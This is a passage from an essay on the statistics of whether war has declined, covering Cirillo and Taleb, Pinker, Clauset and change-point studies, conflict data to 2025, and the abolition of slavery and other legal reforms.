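The waiting times between wars are easier to interpret. Suppose that wars above a certain size break out independently of one another and at a constant rate, averaging one every T years. The chance of no such war in t years is then e^(−t/T). The table applies this formula to the average waiting times that Cirillo and Taleb report.

| Deaths of at least | Average wait, raw | Chance of 60 years without one | Average wait, rescaled | Chance of 60 years without one |
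|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 93 years | 52% | 35 years | 18% |
| 10 million | 133 years | 64% | 52 years | 32% |
| 20 million | 247 years | 78% | 73 years | 44% |
| 50 million | 346 years | 84% | 104 years | 56% |

The chance of sixty years without a war of 5 million deaths, if the rate of such wars had not changed, is about 52 percent on the raw figures and 18 percent on the rescaled figures. Neither is low enough to convince a statistician that the rate had changed, but the rescaled figures are much more suggestive of a change.

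The rescaled figures seem more appropriate for this purpose. In Boudicca's time, when the world had about 200 million people, a war had to kill one person in 40 to reach 5 million deaths. In 2015, it had to kill only one in 1,400. If each person's risk of dying in war had stayed the same, wars that large should have become much more frequent as the population grew. The raw average of 93 years includes many centuries when such a war was hardly possible, so it makes the recent peace look more ordinary than it is.

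But rescaling also lowers the threshold for recent wars. Around 1950, when the world had 2.5 billion people, about 1.7 million deaths were equivalent to 5 million today, and some estimates for the Korean War are well above that. Whether there has been a sixty-year gap may therefore depend on which estimates one uses. A threshold of 10 million avoids most of this difficulty, and the chance at that threshold is 32 percent.

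The assumption of a constant rate is not quite right either, at least for the full two thousand years. If the rate were constant, the raw gaps between wars of 5 million deaths would differ from their mean by about 68 years on average, but Cirillo and Taleb report 114. So the wars are more clustered than chance alone would make them, probably in part because ancient wars are missing from the records.

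### The search for a trend

Cirillo and Taleb formally tested for a trend using only the conflicts since 1500, for which the records are better. They asked whether large wars follow a homogeneous Poisson process, the simplest stationary process for events in time. In such a process, the chance of a new war is the same every year, no matter how long ago the last one was. The gaps between wars should then follow an exponential distribution, the length of one gap should not affect the length of the next, and periods of equal length should have the same expected number of wars.

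The gaps passed the first two checks when Cirillo and Taleb plotted them. For the third, they divided the period into intervals and could not reject the hypothesis that a war was equally likely to fall in any interval. They concluded that humanity has been as violent as usual over the past five hundred years.

Their later chapter makes this result harder to interpret. It charts the same five centuries in twenty-year steps, and the number of recorded conflicts clearly rises, which Cirillo and Taleb suspect is an effect of better record-keeping. If they are right, a roughly constant count of recorded wars would mean that the true number had fallen.

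Elsewhere in the paper they are more careful. After presenting the waiting times, they write that the data "are not in favor (nor against) a structural change in violence". Their evidence supports this claim, but not the much stronger claim that humanity is as violent as ever. They also allow that someone might produce a convincing theory of a more peaceful future, as long as nobody claims to have derived it from the statistics.

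In *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb (2014)*, Taleb uses a separate simulation to test the apparent decline in deaths after 1945. He points out that deaths will almost always seem to fall if the series starts at a peak. He fitted a straight line to the death tolls of about 206 events, beginning with the Second World War, and found that they fell by about 156,000 per event. He then generated 100,000 artificial histories that began with the same war and continued with random draws from the fitted distribution, which stayed the same after 1945. Their slopes averaged −28,000 deaths per event, with a standard deviation of about 404,000. The real slope was therefore only about 0.3 standard deviations steeper than the simulated average, and statisticians usually look for a difference of about two.

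Taleb is right about the peak, but the test could not have detected even a complete end to war. If nobody had died in any of the later events, the line would still have fallen by only about 32,000 deaths per event, because one high point at the end of a series of 200 tilts the line very little. That is almost exactly the average slope in the simulated histories, so the test would have counted this as no change too. The test also could not detect wars becoming less frequent, because Taleb numbers the events in order instead of using calendar years.

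### Pinker's reply

Pinker and Taleb began arguing before the statistical paper existed. In 2012 Taleb posted a short essay, *The "Long Peace" is a Statistical Illusion*, and Pinker replied on his own website, according to ProSocial World's *Steven Pinker and his critics* (2012). Pinker's reply therefore does not address the tests described above, but it shows what he thinks he claimed.

In *Fooled by Belligerence*, Pinker says that the statistics in his book are "almost completely descriptive". They are mostly graphs of what happened, and he never claimed to have found a law he could extrapolate from. He adds that he warned about the problems Taleb raises. The chapter on major wars begins with 21 pages on historians who saw trends in what may have been chance, followed by a dozen on the heavy tail of war sizes. The book also says that power laws of the kind people fit to war deaths have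 no calculable mean. It says that wars between great powers became more destructive from 1500 to 1945, so Taleb's observation that deaths rose after 1914 does not contradict it.

He also insists that the term "long peace" applies only to wars between great powers and between developed states. Cirillo and Taleb count all large conflicts, including civil wars. A test that finds no change in the total could miss a change in how often rich countries fight each other.

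Pinker agrees that luck could explain the long peace, but thinks it unlikely. He points out that states have mostly stopped annexing territory, that they have cut conscription and the share of income they spend on their armies, and that politicians in developed countries no longer discuss going to war with one another. Scholars noticed many of these changes decades ago, so Pinker did not pick them out after a lucky run. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has since weakened the point about territory. Still, if the death tolls alone cannot settle the matter, it is reasonable to look at how governments prepare for war and talk about it.

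Cirillo and Taleb reply in their chapter that one cannot say violence has fallen while remaining unsure whether the risk of an extreme war has fallen. Extreme wars determine nearly all of the mean level of violence, so anyone unsure about that risk is also unsure about the mean. For the same reason, they say, a decline in homicide does not affect anyone's total risk of a violent death.

Cirillo and Taleb are right about the mean if "violence" refers to the number of deaths to expect in the long run. But they overstate the claim about homicide. At the 2021 rate of about 458,000 a year, murderers would kill some 46 million people in a century, more than half the toll of the Second World War. Millions of separate decisions not to draw a knife are also better evidence than a death toll that depends on whether two governments went to war in 1939, if the question is whether people have become less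 inclined to hurt each other.

### Failing to find a change

Spagat accuses Cirillo and Taleb of treating a failure to detect a trend as evidence that there is none, a mistake statisticians often warn against. Cirillo and Taleb assume a model with no trend, find that the data do not contradict it, and conclude that there is no trend.

He illustrates the problem with a coin. Suppose a fair coin comes up heads 250 times in 500 throws, then gets bent and comes up heads 35 times in the next 50. The total is 285 heads in 550 throws, only ten more than a fair coin would give on average. A standard test will not reject the hypothesis that the coin was fair all along, because most of the throws were made while it was fair. A separate test of the last 50 throws does reject it, since a fair coin would give a result at least that lopsided less than one time in a hundred. To find out whether 1945 made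 a difference, we therefore have to compare the wars before and after it directly. Cirillo and Taleb's test on five centuries of wars does not make that comparison. Aaron Clauset later made it, and he could not reject the hypothesis of no change either.

Even a direct comparison may need more time than has passed. In Sense About Science USA's *Is the Risk of War Declining?* (2015), Spagat imagines that the average interval between huge wars rose from 100 to 500 years in 1945. Under the old rate, there would still be a 50 percent chance of no such war between 1945 and 2015. That chance would fall below 5 percent only after about 300 years, so a conventional test would not detect the change until around 2245.

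The same example also shows that the data weakly support Pinker. If the rate had fallen to one war in 500 years, the chance of seventy years without one would be 87 percent instead of 50. A peace of that length is thus about 1.7 times as likely if the rate fell this far as if it stayed the same. Someone who thought both possibilities equally likely in 1945 should have put the probability that the rate had fallen at around 63 percent by 2015.

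Spagat also objects to the assumption that a single process generated all wars from the Roman legions to nuclear weapons. Cirillo and Taleb say they don't assume this, since wars in different centuries had different causes. But when they use the average waiting time between wars over two millennia to judge the decades since 1945, they do assume that the probability of war stayed much the same, whatever the causes were, and Pinker disputes this assumption.

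Spagat thinks the sizes and dates of wars support the two sides about equally. He thinks other evidence, including the rise of the European Union and the near-disappearance of slavery and public torture, favours a decline. A losing sports team that wins four games in a row may just be lucky, but it would be foolish to ignore that it has hired a new coach and several better players. In *Ask a statistician*, a column for the magazine Significance, Spagat calls another really huge war possible but extremely unlikely. Sixteen researchers were still discussing the question in 2025, in Gartzke, Spagat and colleagues' *Is the decline of war a delusion?*

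Premise 1 therefore has much weaker support for war than for homicide. The fall in English homicide shows up in many thousands of separate cases over several centuries, while the evidence for a decline in war depends largely on a few wars not having happened.

### Rarer wars and larger losses

Both sides agree that the worst possible war has become worse. Cirillo and Taleb note that a war in ancient Italy could affect Gaul but not Australia. No ancient army could have come close to the ceiling H. With modern weapons and a connected world, a war could in principle kill everyone, even if people have not become more belligerent.

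Pinker accepts that wars may have become less likely while the most severe war imaginable has become more damaging, so he calls it meaningless to ask whether the world is safer overall. He also argues that planning for every conceivable catastrophe does harm of its own, and blames such thinking for the Iraq War and for bloated military budgets. He thinks all-out nuclear war was more likely at the height of the Cold War than afterwards.

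Expected deaths from war can rise even as the typical century becomes more peaceful. Suppose, for example, that wars used to kill 20 million people every century. States then become so peaceful that these wars stop, but they also acquire weapons that create a 1 percent chance per century of a war that kills 4 billion. In 99 centuries out of 100, nobody dies in war, yet the expected number of deaths has doubled to 40 million per century. People in a quiet century could truthfully say that they were gentler than their ancestors, but they would be wrong to conclude that their growing power had made them safer.

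## Tests for a change after 1945 and the record to 2025

Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, compared the wars before and after 1945 and found that the decades since the Second World War could easily be an ordinary quiet spell. Other researchers, using much the same lists of wars, have concluded that something did change, and they usually date the change to around 1950. The conclusions differ mainly because the researchers count different things.

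### Clauset's simulated histories

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) describes a test that Clauset first published a year earlier. The data are the Correlates of War project's 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and killed at least 1,000 people in battle. The largest is the Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths. (Cirillo and Taleb's figure of 73 million includes civilians.) On average, a war began every 1.91 years.

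Clauset started from Richardson's model, in which the sizes of wars follow a power law and the chance of a new war is the same every year. Both parts fit the data well. For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the tail exponent is about 0.53, so the largest wars dominate the death toll even more than in Cirillo and Taleb's data.

He then used the model to generate alternative histories. In each one, he kept the real starting years of the 95 wars but gave every war a size drawn at random from the 95 real sizes. A war that began in 1950 was therefore just as likely to become enormous as one that began in 1914. He repeated this many times to see how often long quiet spells appear when nothing has changed. He called a war large if it was in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

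| Years | Large wars | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 only | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

About 62 percent of the simulated histories contained a stretch of at least 64 years with no more than five large wars, and 11 percent contained a run of violence like that of 1914 to 1939. In the same model, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is about 43 percent per century.

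Clauset also estimated how long the peace would have to last before it counted as a trend. He continued the simulations beyond 2003 and compared them with the actual record, which he extended by assuming a large war every 12.8 years. It took about another 100 years for the total number of large wars in the extended record to be lower than in 95 percent of the simulations. Even with no large wars after 2003, this would happen only a few decades sooner.

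He says that a change is possible but cannot have been dramatic, and that 95 wars are too few for a sensitive test. He also finds his result hard to explain, because the number of states, the world's population, trade and weapons changed enormously while the number and size of wars stayed about the same. He suggests that war may have become rarer among the European powers while it became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. A worldwide test would then miss a real change among some of the richest and most powerful countries.

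The 62 percent figure is also weaker evidence against the long peace than it appears. Clauset counted a simulated history if it had a quiet spell anywhere in 181 years, but the long peace is a claim about one particular date, 1945. He also drew the sizes of the simulated wars from all 95 wars, including those after 1945, so any decline after that date had already lowered the baseline he compared it with.

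### How easily a halved rate could be missed

A calculation with Clauset's rates shows how hard it is to detect a decline in large wars over 64 years. If large wars break out independently and μ of them are expected in a period, the Poisson formula gives the chance of exactly k as e^(−μ)μ^k/k!. At the old rate of one every 6.2 years, we would expect 10.3 large wars in 64 years. The chance of five or fewer is 5.6 percent, and the chance of four or fewer is 2.4 percent. Five large wars occurred, but only four or fewer would count as evidence of a decline by the usual 5 percent standard.

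If the rate really did halve in 1940, we would expect 5.2 large wars, and the chance of four or fewer would be 41 percent. A researcher would therefore miss the halving 59 percent of the time. Detecting it four times out of five would require about 124 years of data, which we won't have until the 2060s. Even that is optimistic, because the calculation treats the old rate as known exactly, although it is estimated from only 19 wars.

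The result also depends on which earlier years we use for comparison. More than half of the 19 large wars before 1940 began after 1913. Only nine began in the 91 years from 1823 to 1913, or one every 10.1 years. If that rate had continued after 1939, the chance of five or fewer large wars in 64 years would have been 39 percent. On these figures, the post-war decades were much more peaceful than the era of the world wars, but hardly more peaceful than the nineteenth century.

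### Deaths or deaths per person

Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the Decline of War*, changed several of Clauset's choices. They preferred a longer list compiled by the political scientist Kristian Gleditsch, which covers 574 wars from 1816 to 2007, including civil wars. They also divided each war's battle deaths by the world population in the year it began. By this measure, the Second World War killed 781 people per 100,000 and the First World War 499. The next largest, the American Civil War, killed 52 per 100,000.

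Their test uses the wars up to 1945 to estimate how likely the later record would be if nothing had changed. Only one of those 362 wars killed as many as 781 people per 100,000, so each later war would have had a 1 in 362 chance of being that deadly. None of the 212 wars after 1945 was that deadly, and the chance of that would be (361/362)^212, or 56 percent. Two earlier wars reached 499 per 100,000, so at that threshold the chance falls to 31 percent. At 52 per 100,000 it is 17 percent.

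Spagat and van Weezel repeated the calculation for every smaller threshold. The probability jumps to 47 percent at 51 deaths per 100,000, because the last phase of the Chinese Civil War was that deadly and began just after 1945. It falls again as more of the older wars are included, then rises above 80 percent once the threshold is low enough to include the Korean, Vietnam and Iran-Iraq wars and the war in southern Sudan. It never drops below 5 percent. There is weak evidence of a decline at most thresholds.

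The result is very different with 1950 as the dividing year. Spagat and van Weezel date a war by the year it began, so the Chinese Civil War and the Korean War fall in the earlier period, as do all eight of the largest wars relative to population. They could then reject the hypothesis of no change at the 5 percent level for many thresholds, and at the 1 percent level for some. But they agree with Clauset that there is too little data for a strong conclusion about wars as large as the First World War.

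They also varied their choices one at a time. Switching between Gleditsch's list and the Correlates of War made no difference. Leaving out civil wars weakened the evidence, probably just because fewer wars remained. Dividing by population mattered most, and without it they found no comparable decline.

Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, reached a similar conclusion by another method. He estimated the share of wars above a given size from the wars before a possible break, then updated that estimate with the wars after it. He calculated the probability of a decline as the fraction of random draws in which the updated share was lower than the original. He tried every year from 1859 to 1970 as the break and averaged the results over many war sizes. When he measured war size in deaths per person, the probability exceeded 0.66 for every break from 1940 onwards and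 was highest for 1947. When he used absolute deaths, it never exceeded 0.37.

Both figures probably understate the evidence for a change. The updated share combines the wars from before and after the break, so it cannot move far from the original share. The average for absolute deaths also includes a threshold of 1,000 deaths, which every war on the list reaches, so the probability of a decline at that threshold is zero by construction.

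Clauset objects to dividing war deaths by world population at all, because doing so assumes that if Canada's population doubled, a war in Yemen would become more violent. World population has grown so much in two centuries that dividing by it makes almost any steady series of wars appear to decline. Spagat and van Weezel, like Pinker, are interested in each person's risk, and they note that both results can be true.

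Neither measure directly shows how willing people are to fight. Suppose the leaders of 1850 and the leaders of 2000 were equally ready to accept a war with 500,000 deaths. The later war would kill about a fifth as large a share of humanity, even though the leaders were no more reluctant. But the later leaders had far more people to conscript and much deadlier weapons, so if they fought wars no larger than before, they were using less of their power. Studies by Falk and Hildebolt and by Oka and colleagues suggest that deaths rise with population, but more slowly. A fair correction would therefore fall between Clauset's and Spagat's.

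### Searching for the break

Moving the dividing year from 1945 to 1950 after looking at the data will arouse suspicion, because two of the deadliest wars since the Second World War began in those five years. A better method is to have a statistical procedure search for the date and to correct for the number of dates it tried.

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, looked for a change in absolute battle deaths across the same list of 95 wars that Clauset used. They found that the most likely break was in 1950, after which wars seem to have become less deadly. So dividing deaths by population cannot explain the whole disagreement.

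An important difference is that Clauset counted only the largest quarter of wars, while Nygård and his colleagues modelled all of them. According to slides from a talk at the University of Oslo, the group describes the chance that a war kills at most z people in battle with the formula

Pr(Z ≤ z) = [x/(1 + x)]^α, where x = ((z − 1000)/μ)^θ.

The number μ sets the scale, θ is the tail exponent, and α adjusts the shape of the curve for smaller wars. For very large z, the formula behaves like an ordinary power law. A change in the size of typical wars affects dozens of data points and is fairly easy to detect. But typical wars can become smaller while the risk of an enormous one stays the same.

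The date of the break is uncertain. An earlier calculation by the same group pointed to 1965. Nils Lid Hjort, one of the statisticians, later told the Norwegian research magazine Apollon that the Korean War was the best guess, but the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War.

In *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020) allowed for any number of breaks. Their procedure cuts the sequence of wars into segments and scores each segment by how poorly a single distribution fits it. More cuts always improve the fit, so the procedure adds a penalty that grows with the number of cuts, then looks for the set of cuts with the lowest total of scores and penalty. They made no assumption about the shape of the distribution and gave extra weight to the largest wars.

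They tested the procedure on artificial data before applying it to real wars. When they generated data without any break, one type of penalty produced false alarms in about 44 percent of trials. With the other, the procedure reported three or more breaks about 64 percent of the time. They therefore trusted only breaks that appeared with both penalties.

In the Correlates of War data, which for this study included civil and colonial wars, Fagan and colleagues found two such breaks in absolute deaths, in 1913 and 1946. When they divided by population, the two penalties no longer gave the same result, and the candidate years included 1883, 1912, 1952 and 1994. In Gleditsch's list, the only break found under both penalties was in deaths per person, in 1994. Fagan and colleagues warn that a sudden change in population growth can create or hide a break, so they treat absolute deaths and deaths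 per person separately.

Two breaks, one on either side of the world wars, fit the earlier comparison with the nineteenth century. Fagan and colleagues say their result supports the long peace, but they argue this on the grounds that 1910 to 1950 was exceptionally violent. If so, the years after 1946 may have been a return to normal. A return to normal is not enough to support the argument that people become gentler as they gain power, which implies that they should have been more peaceful in 1990 than in 1890.

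### How often wars start and how far they escalate

War deaths can fall because fewer wars break out or because wars stay smaller. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, a prominent critic of the long peace, addressed the second possibility in *Only the Dead* (2019). Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel report in *After the Hemoclysm* that he fitted one power law to wars up to the end of the Second World War and another to wars since. He could not reject the hypothesis that both had the same slope, and he concluded that the pattern had continued. He did not dispute that battle deaths have fallen since 1945.

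The slope measures escalation. In a power law, the chance that a war of a given size grows at least tenfold is 10 to the power of minus the tail exponent. Spagat and van Weezel's estimates for the Correlates of War data are equivalent to tail exponents of 0.54 before 1946 and 0.55 afterwards. Before 1946, a war that had killed 100,000 people in battle thus had about a 29 percent chance of going on to kill at least a million, compared with about 28 percent afterwards. If leaders had become much more sensitive to bloodshed, we might expect them to stop more wars before the death toll grew that large.

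However, very few wars since 1945 have been large enough to affect this estimate. Spagat and van Weezel point out that the data fit equally well with the hypothesis that wars with more than 5 million battle deaths became almost impossible after 1945. No later war has come close to that size. An unchanged slope among middle-sized wars is therefore weak evidence about the largest ones.

Whether wars have begun less often since 1945 depends on the dataset. Van Weezel includes civil wars and finds that about three wars a year have begun since 1816, with no clear trend. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel find a large fall in the number of wars beginning after 1950, using a newer dataset called Project Mars. It covers 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, defined as wars in which organised armies fought each other directly and at least 500 people died on the battlefield. The fall remains clear when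 they count only wars above the median size, and is clearer when they measure size relative to population.

They prefer this dataset because they consider the Correlates of War list of interstate wars badly biased. For the years before 1920, the list includes only states that Britain or France recognised at the time, so it has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and China appears to be at peace until 1884, long after the Opium Wars. Most of the missing wars are from the nineteenth century. My count of nine large wars from Clauset's figures for 1823 to 1913 is therefore probably too low, and the post-war decades may have been more peaceful relative to the nineteenth century than that calculation suggests.

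Project Mars is also limited because it leaves out guerrilla wars. If rebels increasingly avoided open battle after 1950, conventional wars would have become rarer even if people fought just as often. Spagat and his colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion applies only to conventional war, but they say they know of no purely unconventional war with enough deaths in action to rank among the ten largest.

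As with homicide, better medicine may explain part of the decline. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal has argued that army doctors now save many soldiers who would once have died. Some recent wars may be missing from the lists because they fell just short of 1,000 deaths. Spagat and his colleagues accept that this happens, but regard the effort to save soldiers as part of the decline in war deaths. That is reasonable for measuring how dangerous war is, but less helpful for judging whether people have become less willing to shoot at each other.

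Counting only battle deaths also has the opposite effect, because it leaves out disease. In every war the United States fought before the Second World War, more American soldiers died of infectious diseases than of enemy action. The Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China probably killed tens of millions of people, but Project Mars records only about 100,000 killed in action. Including these deaths would make the nineteenth century look much worse.

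The table compares the main tests.

| Study | Wars | Measure of size | Break year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset | 95 between states | Absolute, largest quarter | Fixed | No change detected |
| Nygård and colleagues | The same 95 | Absolute, all sizes | Searched for | Decline, most likely from 1950 |
| Spagat and van Weezel | 574, with civil wars | Per person | Fixed at 1945 or 1950 | Significant only for 1950 |
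| van Weezel | 570, with civil wars | Both | Searched for | Likely decline from 1947, per person only |
| Fagan and colleagues | Two lists, with civil wars | Both | Searched for | 1913 and 1946 in one list, 1994 in the other |
| Spagat and colleagues | 252 conventional | Both | 1950 | Fewer wars, including fewer large ones |

The results favour a decline in the middle of the range. Several methods point to a change between 1945 and 1950, and one of them uses the same wars as Clauset without dividing by population. The studies are not independent, though, because their lists of wars overlap heavily and some researchers worked on more than one study. Decades before anyone ran these tests, political scientists such as Robert Jervis had described the Korean War as a turning point in the Cold War, which makes the choice of 1950 more defensible. But none of the tests can show whether the risk of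 a third world war has fallen.

### The record to 2025

The data in all these studies end by 2011, and the years since have been much more violent. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden publishes the standard annual counts. It calls a conflict state-based if at least one party is a government and at least 25 people die in battle in a year. Its total for organized violence adds fighting between non-state groups, such as drug cartels, and one-sided violence, in which armed groups or governments deliberately kill civilians.

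According to a June press release from Uppsala University (*UCDP*, 2026), there were 65 state-based conflicts in 2025. Eight of them were between states, up from two in 2023. Both 2025 counts are the highest since records began in 1946. Thirteen conflicts reached 1,000 battle deaths, the most since 1992. In total, organized violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025.

Organized violence killed more people in 2022 than in 2025, although NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* (2026) described the 2025 death toll as the highest since the Rwandan genocide in 1994. The mistake is understandable, because Uppsala revises its figures as more information arrives. *Organized violence 1989–2022, and the return of conflict between states* (Davies, Pettersson and Öberg, 2023) first put the toll for 2022 at 237,000, slightly below the figure for 2025. A year later, *Organized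 violence 1989–2023, and the prevalence of organized crime groups* (Davies, Engström and colleagues, 2024) raised it to 310,000.

The count for 2024 also rose, from almost 160,000 in the annual article by Davies, Pettersson and Sollenberg to PRIO's current figure of 188,000. The rates in the next table use the latest count available for each year and a world population of 8.0 billion in 2022, rising to 8.2 billion in 2025.

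| Year | Earlier count | Latest count | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 237,000 | 310,000 | 3.9 |
| 2023 | | 154,000 | 1.9 |
| 2024 | 160,000 | 188,000 | 2.3 |
| 2025 | | 244,600 | 3.0 |

The 2025 figure could still overtake the one for 2022. If it eventually rises by the same proportion as the 2022 figure did, it will reach about 320,000.

These rates are high for recent decades but low by the standards of the world wars. The Second World War killed 781 people per 100,000 in battle over six years, or about 130 a year. State-based conflicts killed about 153,000 people in 2025 (Rustad 2026, *Conflict Trends*, PRIO), or 1.9 per 100,000, roughly one seventieth of the annual rate in the Second World War. Even the rate for all organized violence in 2025 was about half the world's homicide rate in 2021.

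The number of conflicts is a less useful guide than the number of deaths. A border clash that kills 30 soldiers counts as one conflict, just like the war in Ukraine. The 65 conflicts took place in only 35 countries, and Myanmar and Israel had five each. There are also many more states now than in 1946, so more governments can become involved in a conflict. Still, the number of conflicts between states quadrupled in two years, which is hard to dismiss as an effect of counting. These conflicts include fighting between India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, although none of the conflicts Uppsala names was a direct war between great powers.

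Most of the deaths in 2025 came from a few places. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people, about 62 percent of all battle-related deaths. Deaths from one-sided violence rose more than fivefold to 76,500, mainly because a paramilitary force massacred civilians after it captured the Sudanese city of El Fasher.

The recent figures are a bigger problem for Pinker's New Peace, the decline since 1989, than for the long peace. Fagan and colleagues find a break in 1994, which fits his account, but their data end too early to show whether the change lasted. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Conflicts Between States Highest Level Since World War II*, which summarises Rustad's report, every year since 2013 has been more violent than nearly every earlier year after the Cold War. Rustad also finds that state-based conflicts killed more people from 2021 to 2025 than in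 the previous twenty years.

The war in Ukraine easily passes Clauset's threshold for a large war. If it is the only war between states to have done so since 2003, there were six large wars in the 86 years from 1940 to 2025, or about one every 14 years. At the average rate from 1823 to 1939, the chance of six or fewer in that time would be about 1.5 percent. At the rate from 1823 to 1913, it would be about 25 percent. So even with the war in Ukraine included, large wars between states have been unusually rare since 1940 compared with the whole period from 1823 to 1939, but not clearly rarer than they were before 1914.

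## Laws and institutions as a record of who counts

Laws are easier to track than the risk of a great war, because governments pass them on known dates and usually give reasons. In the past 250 years, nearly all governments have abolished slavery and judicial torture, most have given up the death penalty, and most have decriminalized homosexuality. Women can vote almost everywhere that men can. These reforms are the main evidence for premise 2, the claim that the moral circle widened.

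| Reform | Early cases | Some later cases | Recent position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition of slavery | Vermont 1777, British colonies 1833 | United States 1865, Brazil 1888, Saudi Arabia 1962, Mauritania 1981 | Legal ownership of people in no country |
| Abolition of judicial torture | Prussia 1754, Austria 1776 | France in the 1780s, Russia 1801 | More than 170 states in the 1984 UN convention against torture |
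| Abolition of the death penalty | Venezuela 1863 | Britain 1965 (for murder), France 1981 | 113 countries for all crimes at the end of 2024, up from 16 in 1977 |
| Votes for women | New Zealand 1893 | Britain 1918 and 1928, France 1944, Switzerland 1971 | Nearly every country that holds national elections |
| Decriminalization of homosexuality | France 1791 | England and Wales 1967, India 2018 | Still a crime in about 65 of 193 UN members |

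The death penalty counts come from Amnesty International, and the last figure from ILGA World, a federation of gay rights groups.

Practice lags behind the law. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021, and Amnesty reported torture or other ill-treatment in 141 countries in the five years to 2014. Still, an enslaver today usually has to hide what he does, whereas a Jamaican planter in 1780 could call on the authorities to catch a runaway.

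Governments have also reversed some reforms. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, restored it under Napoleon in 1802, and abolished it for good only in 1848. Uganda introduced the death penalty for some homosexual acts in 2023, and Iraq, Mali and Burkina Faso made homosexuality a crime in 2024 and 2025. The Taliban, who retook Afghanistan in 2021, have barred girls from secondary school and women from university. The Democratic Republic of the Congo ended a twenty-year pause on executions in 2024. Amnesty recorded 1,518 executions worldwide that year, the most since 2015, not counting the thousands it believes China carried out. Yet only 15 countries executed anyone, the fewest Amnesty had ever recorded.

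The country counts overstate how many countries changed their minds independently. Britain wrote bans on homosexual acts into the criminal codes of India and many other colonies, and many governments kept them after independence. Countries must abolish the death penalty to join the European Union, and much of eastern Europe abolished it in the 1990s. Saudi Arabia abolished slavery partly because of foreign pressure.

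The list also mixes different kinds of change. The philosopher Hanno Sauer, in *Moral Teleology* (2023), treats the widening of the circle as only one kind of moral progress, and often a by-product of others. Other kinds include dropping a bad rule, which he calls demoralization, and treating those already inside the circle more equally. An English judge who jailed men for homosexual acts in 1950 would still have sentenced their murderers to death. Parliament's 1967 reform reflected a change in its view of sex more than in its view of whether gay men's lives mattered. Of the five reforms, the abolition of slavery is the clearest case of people gaining a standing that the law had denied them.

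### Atlantic slavery

Slavery is far older than European sea power. Greeks and Romans depended on it, Vikings raided for captives, and traders marched people across the Sahara for centuries. European ships and money increased its scale. David Eltis and other historians built the Voyages database from records of slaving voyages and used it to estimate how many Africans the ships took on board.

| Years | Africans taken on board |
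|---|---|
| 1501–1600 | 278,000 |
| 1601–1700 | 1,876,000 |
| 1701–1800 | 6,495,000 |
| 1801–1866 | 3,874,000 |

Traders forced an average of about 65,000 people a year onto slave ships in the eighteenth century, 23 times the yearly average in the sixteenth. About 1.8 million of the 12.5 million people in the table died at sea.

In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the historian Christopher Brown describes slave traders as powerful in some ways and very weak in others. On the African coast, malaria and yellow fever killed 40 to 50 percent of newly arrived Europeans within six months. West African elites captured people and sold them to the traders. In the Americas, slaveholders had nearly all the power. They kept control by terror, cutting off ears and arms, and skin colour made escapees easy to recognise.

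Merchants at home needed only credit and insurance to take part in the slave trade. In 1781 the crew of the Liverpool slave ship *Zong* threw some 130 Africans overboard, and the owners claimed insurance for them as lost cargo. A jury found for the owners, though judges later ordered a new trial.

Europeans' moral circle at the time helped decide whom they enslaved. In the ancient Mediterranean, slavery was a misfortune that could happen to anyone. With the rise of Christendom and Islam, Brown says, people came to think that they should enslave only those outside their own faith. Western European Christians still massacred and beheaded each other, but they did not enslave each other. As this protection spread to everyone who shared the faith, slave traders looked for people outside it.

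Meanwhile, the traders' home countries were growing safer. British merchants built the largest slave trade of the eighteenth century during a long decline in England's homicide rate. For almost three hundred years, Europeans treated Africans worse as Europe's wealth and technical power grew.

### From Quaker meetings to Parliament

Brown finds no movement to abolish slavery as such before the eighteenth century, although moral objections to it were older. Roman and medieval lawyers had called it contrary to nature, and in the sixteenth century the friar Bartolomé de las Casas disputed the Spanish crown's right to enslave the people it had conquered. Brown compares this objection without action to his own walk to work in New York, where he passes homeless people lying on warm grates, thinks somebody should do something, and then remembers he is late.

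The Quakers, a pacifist denomination without priests in which any member could speak, were the first community to question slaveholding consistently. Some objected as early as the 1680s, although others owned or traded slaves. By the 1770s, Quakers in Pennsylvania were requiring members to reject slavery. They lived among slaves, but the local economy could manage without slavery, since slaves usually made up only 5 to 10 percent of the population in the northern colonies. Barbados also had many Quakers, but its economy depended on sugar and slavery. Other Quakers there quickly silenced those who objected, and no abolitionist movement grew. The comparison suggests that the same religious teaching had much more effect where the economy depended less on slavery.

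During their quarrel, Britain and its American colonies then began to blame each other for slavery. Colonists claimed natural rights, British writers called them hypocrites for owning slaves, and the colonists answered that British ships had brought the slaves. According to Brown, neither side was proposing abolition. But once people treated slavery as somebody's fault, they could show their own virtue by opposing it. Revolution 250 Podcast's *Moral Capital* summarises Brown's thesis as the claim that abolition became a way for Britons to restore their "moral capital" after the American Revolution.

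Thomas Clarkson and his allies began a national campaign against the slave trade in 1787, and hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions. Few of them had any stake in the colonies, so signing was easy. Parliament acted when unrelated political changes gave it the opportunity. A ministry that included several opponents of the trade took office in 1806 and lasted only about a year, but it secured a ban on the trade in 1807. The Reform Act of 1832 widened the franchise, and the new Parliament voted for emancipation a year later. Parliament paid slave owners £20 million, about 40 percent of the government's annual spending. The roughly 800,000 people it freed got no compensation, and most of them had to go on working for their former owners until 1838.

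### Interest, conviction or luck

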